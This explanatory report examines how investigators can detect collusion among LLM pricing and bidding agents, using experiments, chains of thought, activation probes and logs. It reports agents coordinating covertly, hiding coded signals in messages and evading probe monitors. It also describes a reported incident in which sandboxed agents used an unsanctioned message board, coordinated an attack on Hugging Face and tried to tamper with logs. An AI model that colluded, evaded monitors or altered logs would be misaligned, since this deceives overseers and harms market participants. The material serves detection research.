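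A common response is hardest to tell from the secret-key scheme of Xu and colleagues, in which each agent combines the key with the round's public data, because both predict the same result for all four changes. The investigator might separate them by giving the two agents the same listing with different reference numbers. Honest bidders have no reason to change their bids, but if the conspirators' function uses the reference number, their bids will no longer be coordinated. Conspirators could avoid this by leaving the reference number out of the function.

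More than one explanation can be true at once. If two instances of a model both tend to imitate their rival's last move, their shared origin explains the habit, and the habit makes them adapt to each other.

### Forcing one seller to cut its price

The forced-deviation test is a way to detect the punishment that sustains a high price in a repeated game. The tester waits until two sellers have settled on a high price, takes control of one for a single round, cuts its price and hands control back. The tester records both sellers' prices over the following rounds and compares them with prices from runs that started from the same point but had no forced cut.

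In the simulated market where the competitive price is 1.47, suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and earn 0.327 each per round. A seller that undercuts does best by charging 1.61, which raises its profit by 0.037 to 0.364. If the other seller's response leaves both charging 1.47 for even one round, the seller that undercut earns 0.104 less in that round than it would have if both had stayed at 1.80. That loss is nearly three times what it gained.

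If the other seller expects its rival to stay at 1.61, its own most profitable price is 1.53, so a cut to about that level may be ordinary competition. A cut to 1.40 looks more like punishment or a mistake.

The return to 1.80 is at least as informative as the cut. A seller that maximized each round's profit would not go back, because its best reply to 1.80 is 1.61. Two such sellers would undercut each other until they reached 1.47. But some markets have price cycles anyway, such as the petrol markets Harrington (2024) describes, where prices rise sharply, fall gradually and then rise again. In such a market, a cut followed by a recovery might have happened without the tester, so the runs without a forced cut are needed for comparison.

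If the other seller cuts its price only when the tester forces its rival to undercut, it is reacting to that rival, which common facts and separate habits can't explain. But this retaliation does not prove an agreement. It may also be too mild or too rare to keep the price high, so the tester should check that a seller loses more profit from retaliation than it gains by undercutting.

A lack of retaliation doesn't rule out coordination either. Agents that take their bids from a secret key don't need to react to a price cut. Others may treat a single low price as a mistake and ignore it, so the test is worth repeating with longer price cuts.

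### Changing the agents in a pricing market

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests several changes in this simulated market. Its sellers run on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and see up to 100 rounds of prices and their own sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. The researchers made sellers patient or short-sighted by stating a discount factor of 0.95 or 0, respectively, in their instructions. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

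| Pair of sellers | Final price | Rise above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | About 0% |
| Both patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, but one runs on a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient LLM and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
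| A patient LLM and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

The first four pairs all use the same base model, so a change of base model can't explain the differences between them. In a typical run, a patient seller charged about 1.80 against another patient seller but 1.65 against a short-sighted one. Its model and instructions were the same in both cases, so it must have been adapting to its rival.

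The pair in which one seller can't see its rival's prices is a one-sided version of the first change in the table of predictions. Hiding the prices removed two-thirds of the price rise. It should have made little difference if the sellers had only shared a habit of charging high prices. The remaining 7% rise could be habit, or the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices may have had less information from which to learn good prices.

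These comparisons are better evidence of adaptation than the study's own test for collusion, which requires high prices to stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Two sellers that each kept a similar high price could pass that test without ever observing the other's price.

Stable coordination collapsed when an LLM met a Q-learning program. No run of either version settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds. The researchers suggest that the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the LLM's attempts to keep prices steady. But replacing an LLM with a Q-learning program changes the agent's origin, its way of learning and its ability to plan all at once, so this experiment can't tell which of them mattered. (The 2% and 8% also make the drop look somewhat larger than it was. For runs that never settled, the study reports the lower of the two final prices.)

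The pair with different model sizes took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model, but ended at nearly the same price. This doesn't show whether the models' shared origin explains the convergence, because both descend from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. A better test would replace one seller's model with another company's and keep everything else the same.

The study also varied the number of patient sellers. It reports price rises of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but measures all of them against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers lower the competitive price, and the study's demand formula gives the right benchmark for each market.

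| Patient sellers | Final price | Reported rise | Competitive price for that many sellers | Rise above that price | Rounds to settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | Did not settle |

By this measure, four sellers overcharged by as much as two did, though they took much longer to reach that level. Five sellers still charged well above the competitive price. Adding sellers made coordination slower and less stable, but it did not bring prices as close to the competitive level as the published percentages suggest.

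The researchers repeated some of the pairings with GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers reached a price of 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price, and a patient and a short-sighted seller reached 2.00, or 36% above it. Judged by profit, the mismatched pair colluded better, although the researchers concluded that the mismatch weakened collusion. Two sellers charging 2.00 would each earn 0.333 a round. At 2.31, which is far above the monopoly price of 1.925, they would each earn only 0.239, barely more than the 0.223 they would earn by competing.

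### Putting noise in a channel, or opening a new one

An investigator who suspects a hidden channel can replace what passes through it with noise. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Numbers Start Talking*, using games where two copies of the same LLM each chose whether to cooperate. Before choosing, the agents exchanged lists of ten numbers with no assigned meaning. These lists were separate from the moves of the game, unlike a code in the last digits of a bid, which would be part of the move itself.

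The agents were instructed to use the numbers as messages in one condition and only to produce random numbers in another. In the control condition, a random number generator supplied the lists. The experiment covered four models and four games.

When the agents used decimal numbers as messages, they relied on only a few. In one-round games, the five most common numbers made up between 65% and 100% of what each model sent, and the most common ones were usually payoffs from the game. In one game, two drivers are blocked by snow. Each gets 3 if both clear it, but a driver who leaves the work to the other gets 5. The most common exchange between GPT-4o agents in this game was ten 3s from the agent with a cooperative personality and ten 5s from the selfish one.

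Buscemi and colleagues then tested whether an agent's choice depended on the most common number in the message it had received. They ran the test separately for each combination of model, game, personalities and number format. The table gives the results for one-round games.

| Source of the numbers | Combinations where the choice depended on the message |
| --- | --- |
| Agents told to communicate | 21 of 60 |
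| Agents asked for random numbers | 23 of 57 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 |

Chance alone would produce about three positive results in each row. Numbers from other agents therefore influenced the agents, even when the sender had no instruction to communicate, but those numbers were not necessarily a code. In another game, GPT-4o agents made the same exchange of 4s and 3s in 18 runs, and the cooperative agent then cooperated in nine and refused in nine.

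The order of the messages may also explain part of the effect, because the second agent wrote its list after reading the first agent's. If the second agent echoed that list, the first could seem to follow the reply when it was only sticking to its own plan. Giving each agent a list from a different run would rule this out, because the numbers would look equally natural but have no connection to the agent's actual partner.

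The design can isolate the effect of a message from the effects of a shared model and shared facts, but it does not show that agents would set up a code unprompted. An auctioneer that suspected a code in A's and B's bids could use the same idea by rounding each bid before the other agent sees it. If the bids then stopped moving together, the removed digits were probably influencing them.

Another approach is to give agents a private channel and see what they do with it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM agents that discuss their plans before acting and are supposed to work toward a common goal, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. The researchers gave two of the agents a secret channel without telling them to misuse it.

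Their definition of collusion compares the group's score on the common goal with its score in normal operation. Let *F* be the score, *x*\* everyone's actions in normal operation, *x̃* the actions of the suspected coalition, and *x̄* a set of reference actions for everyone else. The coalition is Δ-collusive if

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x̃*, *x̄*) ≥ Δ.

For example, if the coalition's choices would reduce the group's score from its normal 100 to 88, the coalition is collusive for any Δ up to 12. *Coalition advantage*, the framework's measure of collusion in actions, also uses regret. An LLM judge separately scores the agents' conversations.

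A lower score could mean only that the two agents did their jobs badly, so the useful comparison is between the same agents with and without the secret channel. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude when they had the channel. In some cases, the agents' messages contained plans to collude, but the agents then often chose non-collusive actions.

A private channel can also change behavior innocently, since two agents may be distracted by their side conversation or coordinate worse with the rest. In one secret exchange that Nakamura and colleagues print, an agent takes a job that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. Giving the two agents an equally busy public channel would help separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra talk. A and B are rivals with no common goal, so this score has no direct equivalent in their auction. An investigator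 could still compare copies of their agents with and without a private channel.

### Agreeing on a meaningless choice

An experimenter can rule out common facts and shared preferences as explanations for agreement by making the choice meaningless. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, divided groups of agents evenly between two options, k and z. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw what every other agent currently supported and picked an option. The agents had no memory and no instruction to agree. The researchers randomly swapped the option names during the experiment to cancel any bias toward one letter.

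Let *m* be the lead of the first option: its share of supporters minus the other option's share. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picked the first option was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. With 60 supporters against 40, *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 joins the majority about 60% of the time, which merely preserves the lead. An agent with β = 3 joins it 77% of the time, so the lead grows. For a group of *N* agents to agree completely within a reasonable time, β has to be above roughly ½ ln *N*, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

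The majority force usually weakened as groups grew. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the researchers timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group of that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. These models are now old. The version published in 2026, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, also puts the limit for advanced models above 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, finding that models recognize a 75% majority in a group of any size but have more trouble recognizing a slim one as the group grows.

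Since no fact favored either option and the swapping removed preferences for a name, the agents must have agreed by adapting to one another's visible choices. This experiment separates the explanations more cleanly than any of the pricing experiments. However, swapping did not cancel the models' strong preference for "yes" over "no". All the agents in a group also ran on the same model, so they shared its tendency to follow the majority. And unlike a seller that could undercut its rivals, they had nothing to gain by departing from the group's choice.

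In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) kept the agents' shared preferences and measured the effect of interaction. They recorded which of two words a model preferred with no history, then simulated groups in which random pairs scored points for choosing the same word. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Interaction sometimes strengthened the model's initial preference, sometimes created one where there was none, and sometimes reversed it. For example, Llama preferred "straight" to "gay" on its own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

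Testing one copy of A's agent alone may therefore give a poor idea of what several copies will do together. Every sufficiently large group that reached agreement settled on the same word, so two unconnected markets full of agents on one model could also arrive at the same convention. The agents within each market would have adapted to one another, but the two markets would match because their agents share a model.

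### Natural experiments in live markets

Outsiders can't hide prices from real sellers or replace their software, but events sometimes make a similar change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no record of when each station adopted the software, so they inferred the dates from abrupt changes in how stations set prices.

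Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when it already expects its margins to change. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an *instrument*, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but should not otherwise affect its margin. The instrument would fail if headquarters changed other policies at the same time.

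Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. An earlier version, the 2020 working paper by Assad and coauthors, reports that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose 28% when both did.

If the software had only cut costs or predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The gains instead seem to come from how competing programs interact. The programs may have learned not to undercut each other, which would be tacit coordination. Shared origin is also possible, because Harrington notes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Identical programs that test prices in step can miss the benefit of undercutting. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* offers a third explanation, in which fast, automated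 reactions support high prices without the usual collusive strategies.

A useful test would compare pairs of stations that use the same supplier with pairs that use different ones. If margins rose just as much in pairs with different suppliers, shared origin would be a weaker explanation, but tacit coordination and fast reactions would both remain possible.

An investigator could use updates to LLM agents' models in the same way that the petrol study uses the arrival of new software. Suppose firm A's supplier updates its model and firm B's does not. Suppose also that the residual correlation between A's and B's bids falls from 0.40 to 0.10, while the correlation between similar pairs with no update falls from 0.30 to 0.25 over the same period. The update then accounts for a drop of about 0.25, if nothing else changed for A or B that week. A lasting drop would suggest shared origin. If the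 correlation recovers over the following weeks, the agents may be adapting to each other again.

An outage can serve as an unplanned forced deviation. If A's model goes offline and A's operator falls back on a fixed high bid for an hour, the investigator can check whether B's agent bids aggressively afterward and then returns to low bids. The timing has to be unrelated to the auction, because a surge in demand that caused an outage would also change what the items are worth. If A and B use the same supplier, both agents may go offline together, and the bids during the outage will reflect only the fallbacks their operators chose.

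## Reading agents' reasoning, internal states and records

Experiments show how an agent reacts to a change, but not why. Investigators can rarely learn more than this about human suspects, because they can't read a person's mind or recover every fact the person saw. AI agents can leave much fuller evidence. Many write out their reasoning before they act, their operators can log everything they read and do, and someone with access to the model can record its internal calculations.

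### Written reasoning

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before its answer. If firm A's agent writes that firm B will leave it alone as long as bids stay low, the investigator may have found the kind of plan that courts usually have to infer from a manager's conduct.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether a regulator could rely on agents' written reasoning to detect collusion. Copies of the same model set prices for 300 rounds in the standard simulated market. They tested nine models in markets with two sellers, and eight of those models also in markets with three. Each agent saw the previous round's prices and its own total profit, and had to reason step by step before choosing a price.

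For the two-seller markets, the researchers compared the causes each agent stated with the causes they found in the data. A second LLM read the agents' reasoning and listed every causal claim, such as that the rival's price affects the agent's sales. The researchers identified causes in the data partly by testing for *Granger causality*, which means that past values of one series improve predictions of another. If seller B's past prices help predict seller A's next price, B's price counts as a cause of A's.

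They then compared the two sets of links among four variables: the agent's price, sales and profit, and its rival's price. Let *J* be the share of all the links found that appear in both sets, and φ the share of those common links that point the same way. The match score is

(3*J* + 2φ + 1)/6,

which is 1 for identical sets and 1/6 for sets with nothing in common. GPT-5, for example, had a *J* of 0.917 and a φ of 0.935, which gives 0.937. (The paper describes rescaling the score to start at 0, but most of its published figures match this formula.)

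Lee and Park also measured an intent gap between the agents' reasoning and their prices. They classified each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral based on its wording. They classified each price as competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was close. The gap is 0 if the reasoning and the prices have the same mix of categories, and 1 if they have no category in common.

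| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Match score, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
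| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | Not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 described the causes of its behavior most accurately and still earned more than it would have in competition. Sonnet earned the most and had the second-lowest match score. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between the index and the match score, but the scores in the table give +0.50. With only nine models, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the study can't establish whether accuracy and collusion are related. It does show that accurate reasoning can occur alongside high prices.

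The two-seller index is probably too high. The paper uses profits per seller of 0.183 under competition and 0.316 under monopoly, but its market settings give 0.223 and 0.337. Sonnet averaged an index of 1.04 under one set of instructions, which should be impossible because two sellers together can't earn more than a monopolist that owns both. With the right benchmarks, the index would be about 0.79 for Sonnet, 0.08 for Haiku and below zero for Mistral. GPT-5's would be about 0.30, which is still above the competitive level.

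The three-seller comparison of reasoning and behavior is weaker evidence. It checks only whether each agent's text mentioned a rival and whether that rival's past prices helped predict the agent's own. GPT-5 had the best average score, 0.594. But the paper also reports that in five of GPT-5's six runs, every seller mentioned and responded to every other seller, which should have produced an average of at least 0.83.

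### Why accurate reasoning can accompany high prices

Suppose a seller's agent writes that its rival has charged 1.80 for twenty rounds, that a price cut would provoke another cut, and that it will therefore stay at 1.80. This explanation may be entirely true and may be the real reason for the price, but it is also a good description of tacit coordination.

The match score can't detect this, because a rival's price influences a seller in both a price war and a cartel. Some of the other links are arithmetic. Profit depends on price and sales in any market, so an agent can score well by mentioning that, whatever its strategy. A monitor that looks for false explanations would find nothing wrong with the agent at 1.80.

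A monitor that looks for cooperative intentions should do better, at least with the two Claude models, whose words largely matched their prices. But the classification is crude. Two sellers that charge the same high price in every round count as neutral, because neither charges more than the other.

Written reasoning can also omit factors that influenced an agent's decision. Lee and Park cite earlier research in which reasoning models acknowledged using a planted hint less than 20% of the time. So if A's agent never mentions B, that is poor evidence that it ignores B.

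The reasoning is still worth reading because it suggests what to check. If A's agent keeps citing a vendor's demand forecast, the investigator can find out whether firm B buys the same forecast. If the agent predicts that B will retaliate, the investigator can give a copy of the agent a history without retaliation and see whether its bid changes. If the agent correctly mentions how much stock is in B's warehouse, the investigator has to explain where that information came from, even if the rest of the reasoning is unreliable.

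### What a linear probe measures

An LLM turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations* or *hidden states*, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces each word. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. To build one, researchers record activations from agents they know to be colluding and agents they know to be honest, then find the set of weights **d** that best separates the two groups. A new agent with activations **z** gets the score

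*s* = **z** · **d**.

If a probe used two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the score would be 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. Real probes use thousands. A high score means that the agent's internal state resembles those of the colluders in the training data, for whatever reason.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) used probes on groups of agents. Committees of four agents chose between two options in 50 scenarios from fields such as medicine and finance. In half the runs, some of the agents had secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. One way to combine the agents' probe scores is to subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. Scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, give 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. This method works best when exactly two agents collude.

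The method separated colluding groups from honest ones perfectly (AUC 1.00) for all four models on committee scenarios from fields left out of training. It was much less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, which included sabotaging a code review and manipulating a stock price. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest groups, the best way of combining the scores caught only 38% of colluding ones.

The probes did better in a blackjack game, although the game also differed from the training scenarios. One agent counted cards and told a partner when to bet more, using a code they had invented beforehand and disguised as ordinary table talk. The best method for each model had an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00. Reading the conversation was far less useful. According to the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when asked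 to look for suspicious behavior.

### Instructions and decisions

In the committee experiments, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* with 2,500 committee discussions in which Qwen3-14B played every agent. They added agents that received the same secret instruction, plus a note that they had decided not to follow it. These agents then refused to collude.

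| Probe | What it had to distinguish | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained by the method of Rose and colleagues | Colluders from refusers | 0.46 |
| Trained on refusers and other honest agents as well | Colluders from refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe | Colluders from refusers, after removing the instruction and private messages from the text the model reads | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents that chose freely whether to join | Colluders from refusers, after the same removal | 0.73 |

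The original method couldn't tell an agent that colluded from one that refused. Training on refusers appeared to fix this, but most of the improvement disappeared when the instruction was removed. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that removing text gives the probe unfamiliar inputs, which could account for some of the drop. The last probe kept more of its accuracy, so activations seem to contain some information about the agent's decision. But its best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

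High scores on the easier comparison, between colluders and ordinary honest agents, mean little because a classifier that used no data from inside the model reached an AUC of 0.88. It used only the length and number of an agent's messages, the agent's place in the speaking order and the size of the committee.

If the managers of firms A and B had told their agents to collude, an investigator with the agents' instructions could read them. A probe is more useful when the goal is hidden, for example because someone trained it into the model. Mohsin and Rahman tested this too. Their instruction-trained probe separated agents with such a goal from agents trained on honest replies with an AUC of 0.995. But at the threshold they had set for 1% false positives, it also flagged 21% of the groups trained on honest replies and 28% of the groups with no extra training.

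When agents drift into tacit coordination, there is no instruction to collude for a probe to detect. Rose and colleagues' closest test of this case used pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work but couldn't send enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way the researchers labeled collusive. The probe methods had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and the agents' written explanations mentioned coordination in only two of those 229 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgment rather than colluded. Either way, a low probe score would be weak evidence that A's and B's agents act independently.

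Colluders may also try to hide from a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss. They did not train any agents to beat the probe, which would be a harder test.

### Linking agents by their hidden states

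A probe scores each agent separately. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, instead measured how much one agent's hidden state reveals about another's. This quantity is their *mutual information*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*),

where *H* is uncertainty measured in bits. If B's agent is equally likely to be in either of two states, and A's state always reveals which, their mutual information is 1 bit. If the states are unrelated, it is 0.

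The method calculates this for every pair of agents and finds the split into two groups that cuts the weakest links. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share 0.8 bits, agents 3 and 4 share 0.8 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1. Each agent's links add up to 1.0, so a group of two agents has a total of 2.0. Separating 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 cuts links worth 0.4. Dividing that by each group's total and adding the results gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The same calculation for separating 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 gives 1.8, so the method selects the first split.

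Berg and colleagues first tried this on twelve small neural networks, split into three groups and rewarded for choosing the same action as the rest of their group. The method cleanly separated one group from the other two in four of five runs. In another version, where two agents switched groups partway through training, it recovered the new groups in all five runs.

They then trained twelve agents that behaved alike without exchanging anything. Each agent learned separately to imitate a fixed rule, which was the same for every agent in its group. Members of a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time when given the same input, and sorting the agents by behavior recovered the three groups without error. But when each agent received its own random input, mutual information was almost the same within the groups found as between them (a ratio of 1.01), and the method correctly found no link.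 When all the agents received the same inputs, it found false groups.

This control provides limited reassurance. Networks that receive unrelated inputs and never communicate have unrelated hidden states, so any accurate measure of mutual information should find nothing. But in the experiments with rewards, agents in the same group received a common target as part of their input. The method may have found those groups because of the target rather than because the agents had learned to work together.

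Giving A's and B's agents unrelated inputs could also hide real covert coordination. The secret-key scheme of Xu and colleagues would fail if the agents received different public data, so the link between their hidden states should disappear too.

### Would two copies of one model raise a false alarm?

If A's and B's agents run on the same model and read exactly the same text, their activations will be identical apart from tiny numerical differences. Their mutual information would be as high as possible, even though the agents have no connection to each other. Different instructions would make the activations less alike, but both agents would still be processing the same auction listing with the same weights. Berg and colleagues' control agents shared no parameters and still formed false groups when they received the same inputs. A mutual-information test that did not account for the shared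 listing would very probably flag two copies that were not coordinating.

A linear probe is less exposed to this problem, because it compares each agent with known colluders rather than with the other agent. In the two probe studies, all the agents in each committee ran on the same model, and the probes still gave many honest agents low scores. But if A's and B's agents share a model, a harmless phrase in the listing that raises one agent's score will probably raise the other's too, so two high scores are not two independent pieces of evidence.

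Neither Berg and colleagues nor the probe studies tested how well their methods distinguish linked from unlinked copies of a model deployed by different operators. Berg and colleagues applied their method to a language model, but the "agents" were four people's names in a single prompt. The method recovered the teams that the prompt described, which does not show that it could detect a link between two bidders.

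A direct test would run pairs of copies of one model on the same auction records and give only some pairs a hidden signal. It would also include pairs on different models. The test would measure how much one agent's hidden state helps predict the other's once the listing is taken into account, which is the counterpart of residual correlation. The honest copies, which receive no signal, would provide the null model.

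### Logs and unexpected channels

A complete log would show which facts both agents had read, which version of the model each used, and whether either had received the other's bids. The investigator could then build a null model from the agents' actual inputs instead of guessing at them. But the log would miss any communication through channels that nobody thought to record.

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes to isolate them began using an unsanctioned message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents used the board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that 700 agents joined the attack and that agents tried to tamper with logs.

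These agents all belonged to one company, so they were not independently deployed, but the case shows that agents can have a way to communicate even when their operator believes they are isolated. Separate deployment therefore doesn't prove that A's and B's agents could not communicate, and an investigator should compare their logs with records the agents can't alter, such as the auctioneer's own timestamps.

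### Who could see both sides?

The evidence about A and B is spread among several organizations.

| Who holds it | Bids | Instructions and logs | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The auctioneer | Both firms' | Neither firm's | Neither agent's |
| Firm A | Its own, plus any that the auction reveals | Its own | Its own agent's, if it runs the model itself |
| A supplier that runs the model for both firms | Those that appear in the text it processes | Whatever passes through its systems, if it keeps the text | Both agents' |
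| Two suppliers, one for each firm | As above, for one firm each | As above, for one firm each | One agent's each |

A firm that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't see its activations, but the developer can. The University of Oxford points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights can be downloaded, can see its activations too. Even if nobody saved them at the time, an investigator with the exact text and model version can run the text through the open-weight model again to get them.

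Investigators can get access by agreement. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. OpenAI redacted parts of their report, though the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A similar investigation of A and B would need the consent of two rivals rather than one company, and possibly of their suppliers.

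The firms shouldn't swap logs, because each log may contain a firm's stock, valuations and plans for future bids, and sharing these could itself help the two coordinate. A neutral examiner could read both logs and report only the findings. The auctioneer could require bidders to give the examiner access as a condition of entering the auction, but this wouldn't necessarily cover their suppliers.

Anyone who wants to examine several companies' agents without the companies' consent needs legal power over them. A private plaintiff in the United States usually has to wait for discovery. The Justice Department can act before any lawsuit by issuing a civil investigative demand, which is an order to produce documents or answer questions. In a criminal case, a grand jury can subpoena evidence. The European Commission can require companies to provide information and can inspect their premises. These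 powers can also be used on a model supplier that is not a suspect, though they are harder to enforce if the supplier is abroad.

Activations are normally discarded once the model has produced its answer, so a demand for existing records may not be enough to obtain them. A closed model's supplier would have to rerun the logged text, and an authority's power to compel new tests is less clear than its power to demand old files. The supplier may also have withdrawn that version of the model. An auctioneer that wants to be able to examine activations later has to make bidders record their agents' inputs, outputs, settings and model versions from the first round, and get suppliers to keep the old versions available.

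## False accusations and the choice of response

The auctioneer has one pair of bidders to check, but a marketplace with 1,000 agents has 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose ten groups of five agents are coordinating and everyone else is honest. Each group contains ten pairs, so 100 pairs are coordinating and 499,400 are not.

Now suppose the marketplace runs a test on every pair that catches 95.8% of the coordinated ones and wrongly flags 5.4% of the rest. It flags about 96 coordinated pairs and about 26,970 innocent ones. Only about 0.4% of its flags are right, because there are about 5,000 innocent pairs for every coordinated one. On average, the test flags each honest agent as coordinating with about 54 others, so practically every agent in the market is under suspicion.

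### Where these error rates come from

Both rates come from the Ethereum auction, where Xu and colleagues tried a detector that flags two bidding identities if the correlation between their residuals reaches 0.80. They built it to find cases where one operator runs several identities, which is lawful in that market, and did not test it on conspiracies. If a regulator treated its flags as evidence of a conspiracy, even a flag that correctly identified a shared operator could be a false accusation.

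The rates are also uncertain. The 95.8% is 23 out of 24 pairs, from only six operators. One operator ran six identities, which make 15 pairs, so that operator may account for most of the result. Allowing for the small number of operators, Xu and colleagues put the detector's AUC between 0.754 and 0.993. They call the 5.4% an "apparent" false-positive rate. The ownership labels cover only half of the builders, so some pairs that look like false alarms may share an unidentified operator. They report results for several thresholds and did not choose 0.80 by weighing the harm from each kind of error.

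### Lower error rates and second tests

If the test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent pairs instead of 5.4%, its flags would be right 1.9% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 0.1%, they would be right 16% of the time. For half of its flags to be right, the test could flag only about one innocent pair in 5,200.

The marketplace could instead run a second test on the pairs that the first flagged. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it would keep 92 of the 96 coordinated pairs but only 1,456 of the 26,970 innocent ones, so 5.9% of the remaining flags would be correct.

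Before any test, the odds that a pair is coordinating are about 1 to 5,000. A flag is 17.7 times as likely for a coordinated pair as for an innocent one (0.958/0.054), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 17.7. The odds are about 1 to 280 after one flag, about 1 to 16 after two, and slightly better than even after three.

The starting odds matter as much as the test. Suppose a tip from an employee had already made it 10% likely that A and B were coordinating. One flag from the same test would raise that to 66%. The test can therefore be useful for checking a pair already under suspicion, even if it is nearly useless for searching a whole market.

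### Tests that share a blind spot

The false-positive rates of the two tests can be multiplied only if an innocent pair flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other innocent pair to be flagged by the second. This condition can easily fail when the agents share a base model.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 agents run on the same popular model. None of the 200 is coordinating, but the shared model makes all 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs of them look coordinated to any behavioral test. The first test still flags 5.4% of all innocent pairs, but most of its false alarms are now pairs that share this model, and further behavioral tests will not clear them.

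| Tests that flag the pair | Coordinated pairs left | Innocent pairs left if errors are independent | Flags that are right | Innocent pairs left if the tests share the blind spot | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 96 | 26,968 | 0.4% | 26,968 | 0.4% |
| Two | 92 | 1,456 | 5.9% | 20,004 | 0.5% |
| Three | 88 | 79 | 53% | 19,902 | 0.4% |
| Four | 84 | 4 | 95% | 19,900 | 0.4% |

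Looking for whole groups has the same problem. The marketplace could investigate only sets of five agents in which the first test flags all ten pairs. If errors were independent, this would find six or seven of the ten real groups and only about two false ones. But any five of the popular model's 200 customers would also qualify, which adds about 2.5 billion false groups.

Tests can also miss the same guilty pairs. Any number of correlation tests would clear sellers that all add 10% to competitive bids.

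A second test is most useful if it would go wrong for different reasons than the first. If the first test found correlated bids, comparing how the two agents write adds little, because a shared model can make both their bids and their writing similar. Forcing A's agent to change its bid and watching whether B's agent reacts is better, because an unconnected copy of the same model should not react. Records of who owns and pays for the agents are better still, because a model's habits can't affect them.

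### Wrongful removals on social platforms

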